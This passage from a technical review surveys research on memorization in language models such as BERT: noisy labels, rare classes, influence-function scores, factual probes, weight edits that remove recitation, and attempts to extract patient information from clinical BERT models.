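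They fine-tuned a large multilingual version of RoBERTa for ten passes on each set. The table gives F1 scores on a corrected test set. The model trained on the corrected labels scored 94.0.

| Source of the labels | Noise (%) | Real errors | Same confusions, placed at random | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, best available label | 15.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
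| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Name lists and databases | 31.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Scores were 17 points higher on average with uniform noise than with real errors. Tänzer and colleagues used uniform noise, so their 0.9% figure is little guide to how much real mistakes lower scores. They also treated the original CoNLL03 labels as correct, but these are the labels NoiseBench uses as its expert-error set. Their noise-free baseline therefore already contained about 5% errors, which lowered scores by 4.2 points in the NoiseBench test.

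Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained for 100 passes and compared the model's predictions with both the noisy and the corrected training labels. With simulated errors, the predictions at first agreed better with the corrected labels, and the model fitted the wrong ones later. With real errors, the predictions agreed better with the noisy labels from the start, so there was no early period in which to stop training before the model fitted the errors. The training method was the same, so the kind of error must explain the difference. Even when the researchers used the test set to choose the best stopping point, the average score rose by only 0.6 points. Training only on the sentences without errors raised it by 8.8 points.

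Pre-training gave no visible protection against fitting the crowd workers' label errors. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on these labels, once starting from its pre-trained weights and once from random weights. Both versions started fitting the errors early.

Merdjanovska and colleagues call this immediate memorization, but some of it may not be memorization in Feldman's sense. If a hospital's annotators mark every note that mentions raw milk as "infection", even when the patient has a milk allergy, a model can learn this as a general rule and repeat the error on notes outside its training data. The memorization score of any one wrongly labelled note would then be close to zero, because models trained without that note would make the same mistake. The results fit this explanation, since real errors also lowered scores on names absent from the training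 data when noise exceeded 30%.

Models don't fit all human errors immediately, either. Human annotators also produced the wrong labels in Li, Fan and colleagues' photographs, yet the model had fitted few of them after two training passes. How quickly a model fits errors seems to depend on whether they form a pattern that it can learn as easily as the task itself.

### Rare classes

A model that ignores labels with little support in the rest of the data may also ignore a genuine class that has few examples. To test this, Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing place names from the CoNLL03 training data, leaving between 5 and 95 of them. They ran the same test with the "other names" class and with two classes in JNLPBA.

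On CoNLL03, BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all on the validation data. Its performance then rose quickly and levelled off at about 100 examples. On JNLPBA, it needed almost 50 examples before it began predicting a class. These results do not contradict Feldman's argument for memorizing singletons, because the thresholds apply to rare labels, not to rare cases within a common class. For example, BERT may recognize an unfamiliar town as a place after seeing thousands of other places.

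Tänzer and colleagues' remedy, ProtoBERT, keeps the pre-trained network but changes how it chooses a class. It averages the vectors of the training examples in each class to get a *prototype*, and then assigns each new word to the class with the nearest prototype. If $f(x)$ is the vector for word $x$, $c_k$ is the prototype of class $k$ and $d$ is the distance between two vectors, then

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\, c_k)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d(f(x),\, c_j)}}.$$

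ProtoBERT treats words that are far from every prototype as ordinary words. Even a class with very few examples has a prototype, so the model can predict it. With only 15 sentences containing place names, ProtoBERT scored 40 points higher than BERT on that class. On WNUT17, a dataset of unusual names, it raised the F1 score from 44.1 to 48.6, but on the full JNLPBA data it scored slightly lower than BERT (73.9 against 75.4). ProtoBERT can also sample rare classes more heavily during training, so prototypes may not explain all of the improvement.

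Pre-training can make a model slower to memorize individual labels, which may explain both BERT's resistance to noisy labels and its weakness on rare classes. Suppose that 12 of a hospital's 10,000 labelled notes carry the label "brucellosis". A model that never learns to use this label will be more accurate if the 12 labels are clerical errors, but it will miss every later case if the patients really had brucellosis.

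The evidence that pre-training helps with noisy labels is stronger than the evidence that it hurts with rare classes. Tänzer and colleagues compared BERT with and without pre-training for noisy labels, but they did not report this comparison for rare classes. BERT without pre-training might need even more examples to learn a rare class. When the rare class had few examples, BERT's training score on that class stayed about as high, and the model tended to learn those examples earlier, so slow memorization doesn't fully explain the failure. BERT could fit the examples but did not apply the label to new sentences. ProtoBERT's better results with the same pre-trained network suggest that the usual classification layer is part of the problem.

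### Scoring memorization with influence functions

The long-tail theory predicts that removing memorized examples should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) tested this on SST-2, on a two-label version of SNLI, and on questions from Yahoo! Answers sorted into ten topics.

Instead of retraining the model without each example, Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with an *influence function*, which calculates how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly less in training. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters and $L(z, \hat\theta)$ the loss on example $z$, which has input $x$ and label $y$. Training has minimized the average loss, so the parameters are at the bottom of a valley. Reducing the weight of $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ moves the bottom by approximately

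$$\epsilon \, H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how steeply the valley curves. The memorization score, called *self-influence*, is the resulting fall in the probability of the example's own label, per unit of $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{M}(z) = -\nabla_\theta P(y \mid x; \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

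An invented model with one parameter gives the right label a probability of 0.8. If the gradient of the loss is −0.2, the gradient of the probability is 0.16. With a curvature of 0.5, the score is 0.16 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.064. If the curvature is only 0.05 because the other examples hardly constrain the parameter, the score is 0.64. An example therefore scores high when the model depends on it for a prediction that the rest of the data does little to support.

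The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks. Even so, when Zheng and Jiang trained three models on SST-2 with different random seeds, the rank correlations between the models' scores were 0.98 or higher. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) also found in *Make Every Example Count* that self-influence rankings were fairly stable when they retrained the same model. The rankings were much less stable when the researchers changed the model's size or design, so a high score depends partly on the model as well as the example.

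To save computation, Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned only the classification layer and the last two of DistilBERT's six layers, so they may have missed some memorization. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) flipped 15% of the labels in 12 classification tasks and fine-tuned BERT and three autoregressive models until the models had memorized the wrong labels. They then replaced individual layers with those from models trained on the correct labels. Replacing one layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization that replacing all 12 would undo. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. As in Feldman and Zhang's image network, memorization was therefore not confined to the last layers.

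### Which examples models memorize, and what removing them costs

The most memorized reviews in SST-2 often contained words that pointed to the wrong label. One negative review called its film "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". The least memorized negative reviews included "A mess". Zheng and Jiang checked this pattern across the dataset using SST-2's sentiment labels for individual phrases. Positive phrases made up 36% of the labelled phrases in the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth.

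The most memorized sentence pairs in SNLI often relied on rare combinations of words. One required the model to treat playing a keyboard as playing the piano, a pairing that appeared only twice in the training data. Another matched "iPod" with "mp3 player", a pairing that appeared once. These resemble Feldman's rare but useful cases. Some other highly ranked examples are ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. One review labelled positive praises the director but complains that the story offers little more than flashing lights and a rattling noise.

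Zheng and Jiang then removed the most memorized examples, retrained the model five times and averaged the results. Removing the top 30% from SST-2 lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 points for removing a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. This supports the theory, but the effect is small. On SST-2, they removed more than 2,000 training examples, and the 0.74-point difference amounts to about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. Feldman and Zhang found a similar difference of 0.8 points for ImageNet.

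Zheng and Jiang did not check, as Feldman and Zhang did, whether the lost accuracy was concentrated on test examples that resembled the removed ones. They also did not try removing the least memorized examples, which did more harm in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*. Their results concern labels, and the effect of removal may differ for text that a model can reproduce word for word. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) removed sequences that were likely to be memorized verbatim, and the model lost almost no utility.

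Removing memorized examples can help or hurt, depending on the quality of the data. Bejan and colleagues removed the 10% of examples with the highest self-influence from TriviaQA, a carefully written set of questions, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 78.1% to 74.6%. They did not compare this with random removal, so part of the fall may come from having less data. On a noisier set of toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments, removing 5% raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.2%. For translation, they used 100 million sentence pairs collected from the web, most of them poor. Keeping only the 10% with the lowest self-influence raised the BLEU score from 21.4 to 30.5.

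High self-influence can also be a poor sign of a real labelling error. Bejan and colleagues scored the self-influence of 205 expert-checked questions, and none of those with wrong labels ranked in the top 20%. When they shuffled 10% of the labels at random, 94% of the artificial errors fell in the top 30%. The sample of real errors is small, but the contrast agrees with the NoiseBench results. If real errors follow a pattern, examples with the same error reinforce one another, so each has little influence of its own. A hospital that deleted its most memorized labels could therefore lose rare diagnoses and still keep many of its annotators' habitual mistakes.

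## Which tasks depend on stored facts: probes, corpus counts and weight edits

Labels memorized in fine-tuning help mainly with similar examples of the same task, whereas facts stored in pre-training could help with many tasks, but only those that require facts missing from the input. To identify those tasks, researchers first had to establish whether BERT stores facts.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

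*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test for models that have not been fine-tuned. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. A template turns the fact into a sentence with the object masked, and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate tokens for the gap. The score is the percentage of facts for which the correct token ranks first, averaged over relations. Every answer is a single token because BERT has no standard way to fill a gap of unknown length.

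The table compares BERT with two simpler methods. One always gives the most common answer for the relation, and the other is a system built for the task. For the first two sources, this system extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences that stated them, and for SQuAD it searched Wikipedia and extracted an answer from the text it found.

| Source of the facts | Facts | Most common answer | Purpose-built system | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
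|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx (41 relations from Wikidata) | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD (rewritten questions) | 305 | – | 37.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

In 2019 it was surprising that BERT could roughly match a system that was given the relevant sentences, though these scores are now of historical interest. The scores are averages, and results varied widely between relations. The larger BERT scored 74.5 on two relations where each subject has exactly one object and vice versa, such as countries and their capitals. It scored 24.3 on relations where subjects and objects can each have several partners, only 2 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On dates of birth it scored 1.4, slightly below that baseline.

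BERT ranked the correct object among its top 100 guesses for about 80% of the T-REx facts. PreCog, the familiarity measure from the GLUE studies, counts a masked word as restored if it is anywhere in the top 100, so it would count many of these facts as restored even when BERT's first guess is wrong.

### Guessing from names and prompts

A correct answer on LAMA may be a guess based on the person's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested the smaller BERT on the native languages of five French-speaking actors. The model predicted French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. The one correct answer may also have come from the name, since Jean is a typical French name.

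Poerner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. They first dropped those in which the answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they then asked BERT what each part of the name suggested, and dropped the question if the correct answer was among its top three predictions. On the remaining questions, the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2 and the larger BERT's from 30.6 to 23.0.

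BERT's lower score on the remaining questions came mostly from losing the clues in the names, rather than from the questions being harder. The researchers tested this by replacing each name with a vector that represents the person or thing itself, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. With these vectors, the smaller BERT scored 29.1 on all the questions and 28.2 on the remaining ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for a model that could not see the names.

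The wording of a prompt can also suggest an answer. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test with the same 41 relations as T-REx, but with every answer equally common within its relation. The larger BERT's score fell from 30.4 on T-REx to 16.5 on the new test, and it still often predicted the same few answers. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation made up 58% of its answers on T-REx and 52% on the new test, even though the five most common correct answers covered 48% of T-REx and only 8% of the new test.

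Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, leaving only "was born in" between two masks. In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included. This also explains why some odd prompts score well. For the city where a person worked, "used to work in" gave 11.0% correct answers and "was born in" gave 40.3%. "Was born in" has the wrong meaning, but the cities BERT associates with it happen to match the test's answers.

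Cao and colleagues conclude that masked language models are not reliable sources of facts, but their results are compatible with BERT storing some facts. BERT scores 16.5% on the new test, while always giving the most common answer would score less than 2%. BERT may still have inferred some of its correct answers from names. Its score may also have dropped partly because a test with evenly spread answers includes more obscure ones, which BERT's training text mentions less often.

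Small changes to a prompt can also disrupt BERT's answers. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted negations into LAMA's statements or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]." A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), reports that BERT's accuracy falls steeply when negations or irrelevant statements are added.

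Masking the subject is a useful check in privacy tests too. If the hospital's model completes "Ilse Corrigan was treated for" with "brucellosis", and still does when her name is masked, that completion is not evidence that the model has memorized her record.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how factual recall depends on the number of relevant training documents. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used software to find such pairs in 2.1 terabytes of text. The count is approximate. Of 300 documents the researchers checked, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of that information.

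BLOOM, an autoregressive model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. On another set of questions, human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those with the fewest documents, so questions about rare facts were not inherently harder.

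These numbers do not apply directly to BERT. Kandpal and colleagues' models made few passes over their training text, but BERT made about 40, so it would have processed ten documents about 400 times in total. BERT was also far smaller, which probably limited how many rare facts it could retain.

To test whether relevant documents cause the better answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full web corpus and once on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second version did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, and both versions did poorly on questions that had few. However, the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second version trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Deleting an equal amount of unrelated text from the first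 version's corpus would have made the comparison fairer.

Larger models recalled more rare facts, but recall improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters (they give both figures) to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is thousands of times larger than the largest model they tested, so the estimate is a poor guide to models trained differently. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still treats rare knowledge as an open problem and lists privacy among the constraints on solving it.

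Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, another family of autoregressive models, a 300-word passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy also improved when the models were instead given three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search.

Storing a fact therefore matters most when the input does not contain it. Most GLUE tasks include the text that the model has to judge. A film review contains the sentiment to be classified, and QNLI supplies both the question and the sentence that may answer it, so recalling specific facts probably helps little with either task. MNLI and RTE may be partial exceptions, because deciding whether one sentence follows from another can require background knowledge.

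### Factual questions compared with translation and reasoning

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, asked how closely models' predictions follow the statistics of their training text, and whether this differs between tasks. They collected pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a task's input and one from its correct output. For an input phrase $s^x$ and an output phrase $s^y$, they calculated

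$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)},$$

where $C(s^x, s^y)$ counts the appearances of both phrases in the same training document and $C(s^x)$ counts those of the input phrase. If "the poet Dante" appeared 1,000 times, and 400 of those documents also contained "Florence", the estimate would be 0.4. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that the model gives to the same output phrases. They call this correlation *distributional memorization*.

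The experiments used Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the correlation exceeded 0.35 at the best phrase length and grew with model size. On the MMLU exam questions that mainly require knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew. The correlation was not statistically significant for translation or for the GSM8K mathematics problems.

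Yet in large enough models, scores on all four tasks rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the training text. Relevant text therefore seems to help models translate without the models copying its statistics. Larger models also produced more translated phrase pairs that were absent from the training text, which suggests they had learned a general skill.

The evidence is strongest for factual questions, but a correlation of 0.35 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model may favour "Florence" after "Dante" because the two words often occur together, without having stored where he was born. The GSM8K result is weaker, since the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems and so had little reasoning ability to explain. But it is consistent with Tighidet and colleagues' finding that newer models rarely rely on remembered answers when they reason about altered Wikipedia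 articles.

Wang and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for each task to resemble the training text more or less closely. All five models did better on TriviaQA with the closer wording. The largest Pythia model scored 28.7% with it and 23.2% with the more distant wording. On GSM8K, scores were higher with the more distant wording, but by at most 1.6 points, which could be chance in a test of 1,319 problems.

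### Removing weight directions that few inputs share

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a model's weights and measured which abilities the model lost, rather than comparing its answers with the training text. They made this edit after training, whereas differential privacy is applied during training.

The edit relies on the *curvature* of the loss, which is how sharply the loss responds when the weights move in a given direction. A single memorized passage has some sharply curved directions, because a small change to the weights along them destroys the exact recall. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so they are nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a large body of text. Directions that many inputs share stay curved in the average. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected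 the flattest directions to hold most of the memorized text.

They first ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For a weight matrix $W$, they recorded each vector $a$ that entered the matrix and the gradient $g$ of the loss at its output, and calculated two averages:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

$A$ describes which input patterns are strong and frequent, and $G$ describes which changes to the output affect the loss most. The next step splits $A$ into directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and $G$ into directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. Each pair of directions defines one way of changing the weight matrix, with an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. This shortcut, called K-FAC, avoids calculating the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be too large to compute.

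The researchers then rewrote the weight matrix as a sum over all the pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

They ranked the pairs by curvature, kept the highest until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. Suppose a tiny matrix has $\lambda$ values of 4 and 1 and $\mu$ values of 3 and 1. Their products give curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The first pair alone reaches 60%, so the edit removes the other three.

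Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to two matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open autoregressive model. Calculating the edit does not require a list of memorized passages, although they used one to choose the layers. They then gave the model 64-token openings from memorized training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 tokens. The share of passages it reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share for memorized historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

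The edited model's accuracy was 95 to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions with a source text supplied. It fell to 74 to 86% on factual recall and 66 to 74% on mathematics. The table gives some of the scores in percent and also includes BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that trains on a list of memorized passages to find and switch off the individual weights that reproduce them.

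| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Exact recitation of quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA with an article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
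| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |

### What the edit removes

The edit also made the model worse at predicting new text, raising its *perplexity*, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 19.0 to 22.8. This general damage could lower scores on many tasks. But BalancedSubnet raised perplexity even more, to 23.6, and reduced accuracy on factual recall and mathematics much less. The pattern of losses therefore probably depends on which weights the edit removed. A stricter test would remove an equal number of randomly chosen directions and compare the same tasks.

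BalancedSubnet's scores also show that a model can stop reciting many training passages and keep 98% of its accuracy on TriviaQA, so exact recitation and factual recall are at least partly separable. However, BalancedSubnet may have blocked the recitation without erasing the memorized text. Given the opening of a memorized passage, the model often repeated the word "measure" over and over, and it could still recite 60% of the quotations.

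The losses in mathematics suggest that the curvature edit removes more than memorized content. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original model's reasoning but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorized sums, or it may have lost a precise calculation method that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. The edit selects directions by how widely inputs share them, which does not show whether a rarely used direction supports a skill or a memory.

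Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% from its original level. The researchers ranked these relations using data from a different model, so the order is approximate, but it fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models recall common facts more reliably. A hospital that applied such an edit to its model might remove the text of Corrigan's note and much of the model's stored information about brucellosis.

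Removing memorized information did much less harm when that information was useless. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of these wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) models such cases with a "barcode", a set of features that carries no general information about the data but may match the errors in particular labels. Memorized text often contains useful information, so deleting it is more likely to hurt performance.

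These results are only indirect evidence about BERT. OLMo-2 7B has about 20 times as many parameters as the larger BERT, predicts text from left to right, and answered the test questions without being fine-tuned on them. If BERT behaves similarly, the edit should do little harm to tasks that supply their own text, including most of GLUE. But Merullo and colleagues warn that memorized text may resurface after further training, and BERT is normally fine-tuned before use.

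### When memorization begins in pre-training

If models memorized text only late in pre-training, stopping early might prevent memorization with little loss in performance. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT, during fine-tuning, learned general patterns before it fitted random labels. Eichin and colleagues found no such separation between learning general patterns and memorizing in the pre-training of Pythia models.

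One study compared passages that the finished model could recite with control passages that it could not. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the loss on memorized passages diverged from the loss on controls after 256 training steps for frequently repeated passages and after 1,000 steps, still less than 1% of training, for rare ones. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost twice the share in the controls. Its score on a grammar test first levelled off at about the same point. Stopping training before the model had memorized much text would therefore also have meant stopping before it had learned basic grammar.

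Some of the early separation may come from how the researchers chose the passages. They selected them by whether the finished model could recite them, and text that is easy to predict is probably also easier to recite. They excluded code and repetitive passages, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The samples were also small, with 32 passages in each of four groups.

Although the model learned grammar and memorized text at the same time, recitation depended on few parameters. With a tiny fraction of them set to zero, the model could recite almost none of the sampled passages, and the smaller interventions raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling one attention head, a unit that passes information between tokens, was enough. Removing recitation this way looks far less damaging than Merullo and colleagues' edit,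 but Eichin and colleagues do not establish how it affects other predictions, so the model may still have lost factual knowledge.

### Using facts learned by rote

A model that has memorized a fact in one form can sometimes learn to use it in others. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained autoregressive models on invented facts, 100 for each of five relations. In the first phase, a meaningless token replaced the relation. For the fact that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother, the model trained 20 times on "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After this phase, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36% of ordinary questions about the facts.

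In the second phase, the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about half the facts, using one wording per relation and a single pass. Accuracy rose to 76%, including on facts left out of this phase and on new wordings. More repetition in the first phase made the second more effective. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes of rote learning and 98% after ten. Even training on one fact with one question, repeated for eight passes, raised this accuracy to about 75%.

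Rote learning helped less when the model had to reason with the facts. After training on some reversed examples, it could name a mother's child for 26% of the facts, up from none. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts rose from 14% to 36% after the full 20 passes, but had not improved after 5, 10 or 15. When the facts were in the prompt, the model correctly answered all of the reversed questions and 95% of the combined ones.

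*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) found that rote learning can also do damage. After 20 passes over a fact, a model could repeat it word for word but answered only half of the rephrased questions. Storing 30 facts one after another lowered its GSM8K score from 86.5% to 48.5%. Many of the lost points came from answers in the wrong format, but with more lenient grading the score still fell from 86% to 72%. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models retained unrelated facts.

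Wu and colleagues' result also matters for privacy. Even if the hospital's model restores Corrigan's diagnosis only in the exact sentence from her note, an attacker who can fine-tune the model on a few known patients might be able to retrieve the diagnosis with an ordinary question. But the invented facts all had the same format, and models that memorized only pairs of names, without the token between them, could not use those pairs later. Hospital notes describe diagnoses in many different ways, so they would probably be harder to retrieve like this.

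## Attempts to extract private text from masked language models

A hospital that pre-trains BERT on its own notes needs to know whether an outsider could recover a patient's diagnosis from the released model. Testing this on real records is difficult because publishing the results could expose the patients. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) therefore used MIMIC-III, a public collection of critical-care records with patients' names removed. They filled the gaps with invented names, continued BERT's pre-training on the modified records, and tried to link the names to medical conditions.

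### Ranking a patient's possible conditions

The collection had 1,247,291 notes on 27,906 patients. In the first test, Lehman and colleagues filled a sentence template with a patient's name and each condition in turn, then ranked the conditions by the probability BERT gave them. They took the correct answers from the patient's ICD-9 codes, the standard codes hospitals use to record diagnoses.

They scored the rankings by AUC, which is the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient does not have. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. BERT scored 0.614, modestly better than random but well below the 0.926 scored by a list that ranked the conditions by how many patients had them, in the same order for everyone.

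The frequency list does well because most ICD-9 codes are rare. A ranking that puts high blood pressure near the top and brucellosis near the bottom will be right about most patients without using information about any of them. BERT also learns which conditions are common, and this alone could lift its score above 0.5. An attacker would therefore have done better with a table of hospital statistics than with the model.

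However, a score below the baseline does not prove that the model has memorized nothing. The frequency list would rank brucellosis low for Ilse Corrigan, the beekeeper in the earlier example, so it fails on the kind of diagnosis that would be most revealing. A few serious leaks may also barely change an average. If BERT had memorized every diagnosis of 50 patients out of 27,906, perfect rankings for those 50 would raise a mean score of 0.614 by less than 0.001. Carlini and colleagues counted individual passages when they attacked GPT-2, which is a better way to detect rare leaks.

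Lehman and colleagues also trained small classifiers on BERT's internal vectors to match names with conditions, but these did not recover the links either. Vakili and Dalianis (2021) report in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?* that Lehman and colleagues' tests on names alone did indicate some memorization. A name alone can still reveal that someone was a patient, and other researchers have used likelihood-ratio tests to look for this kind of disclosure in the same clinical models.

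### Names and conditions in generated text

In a third test, Lehman and colleagues generated 500,000 sentences from clinical BERT without asking about a particular patient. Of the sentences that contained a patient's first or last name, 23.53% also mentioned a condition that a patient with that name had.

Two comparisons make this figure less alarming. Ordinary BERT, which never trained on the notes, reached 12.17%. A clinical BERT trained on notes with many more patient names inserted reached only 4.17%, although it had far more opportunity to associate names with conditions. The percentage therefore seems to depend largely on how often a model's sentences mention common conditions.

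Vakili and Dalianis also counted false matches and found that 28.33% of the sentences with names, among the same 500,000, mentioned a condition that no patient with that name had. Anyone who treated every sentence containing a name and a condition as a disclosure would be wrong slightly more often than right. Shuffling the names among the patients and counting the matches again would be a stricter check, because it would show how many matches arise by chance.

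The sentences Lehman and colleagues generated with BERT were poor English, so it was unclear whether the model had memorized little or the researchers had sampled from it badly. They had chosen each word from BERT's 40 most probable candidates, and 5.54% of their sentences still contained unfilled masks. Vakili and Dalianis used the same model but allowed a wider choice of words and three times as many rounds of revision. They generated 50,000 samples with each of three settings. Unfilled masks almost disappeared, and the mix of common and rare words came closer to that of real notes.

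Better text revealed hardly any more about patients. Correct conditions appeared in 24.1 to 25.5% of the sentences with names, and wrong ones in 28.3 to 29.3%. Ten conditions, many as vague as "pain" or "edema" (swelling), made up most of those the software detected. Many of the names were also doubtful. About 10% of the apparent links came from "Max", which is also an ordinary word in clinical notes. The model used only lowercase letters, so capitalization couldn't distinguish the name from the word. BERT may also have learned some names from books and Wikipedia before training on any notes.

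Even so, Vakili and Dalianis found one note that the model had probably memorized. The model generated passages linking a surname to sudden muscle jerks. No one was harmed because the names are invented, but a hospital's real notes would not have that protection. The study shows that genuine links are hard to find among the false ones, but it does not show that none exist.

An attacker might also try to restore a name that a hospital has removed from a note. Vakili and Dalianis describe a 2020 attempt in which Nakamura and colleagues measured the probability that a clinical BERT gave to the correct first and last names. The probabilities were small, so Nakamura's group concluded that BERT was not vulnerable. Vakili and Dalianis are less certain, because neural networks' probabilities can be inaccurate. A small probability can also be informative if it is much larger than the probability of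 any other name.

### Names from fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning BERT to classify documents rewards memorizing their words less directly than pre-training does, because the model is trained to predict only labels. Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, tested this with 7,501 emails from the energy company Enron, sorted into seven folders, and 430,269 blog posts on 39 topics. They fine-tuned BERT on 80% of each dataset, then replaced the classification layer with BERT's original word-prediction layer and generated 20,000 samples from each model.

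They searched these samples for names of people, organizations and places, numbers, and sums of money that appeared in the fine-tuning data. The models produced at most 9.3% of these items for Enron and 6.2% for the blogs. The highest Enron figure came from ordinary BERT, which had not been fine-tuned on the emails.

Removing everything that also appeared in the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT did not change the pattern. Ordinary BERT produced 4.1% of the remaining personal names from Enron, while the fully fine-tuned model produced 2.3%. Diera and colleagues suggest that many of these names are short combinations of common word pieces, which a model can produce by chance. Names that occurred only once in the data also appeared in the samples almost as often as repeated names. If memorization were responsible, the difference should have been larger.

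The blogs are a small exception. With prompts from other blog posts, the fine-tuned model produced 2.4 percentage points more of the names and numbers than ordinary BERT. The fine-tuned model may have memorized some of them, or it may have learned to write about the things bloggers mention. With prompts from random web pages, the difference was only 0.5 points.

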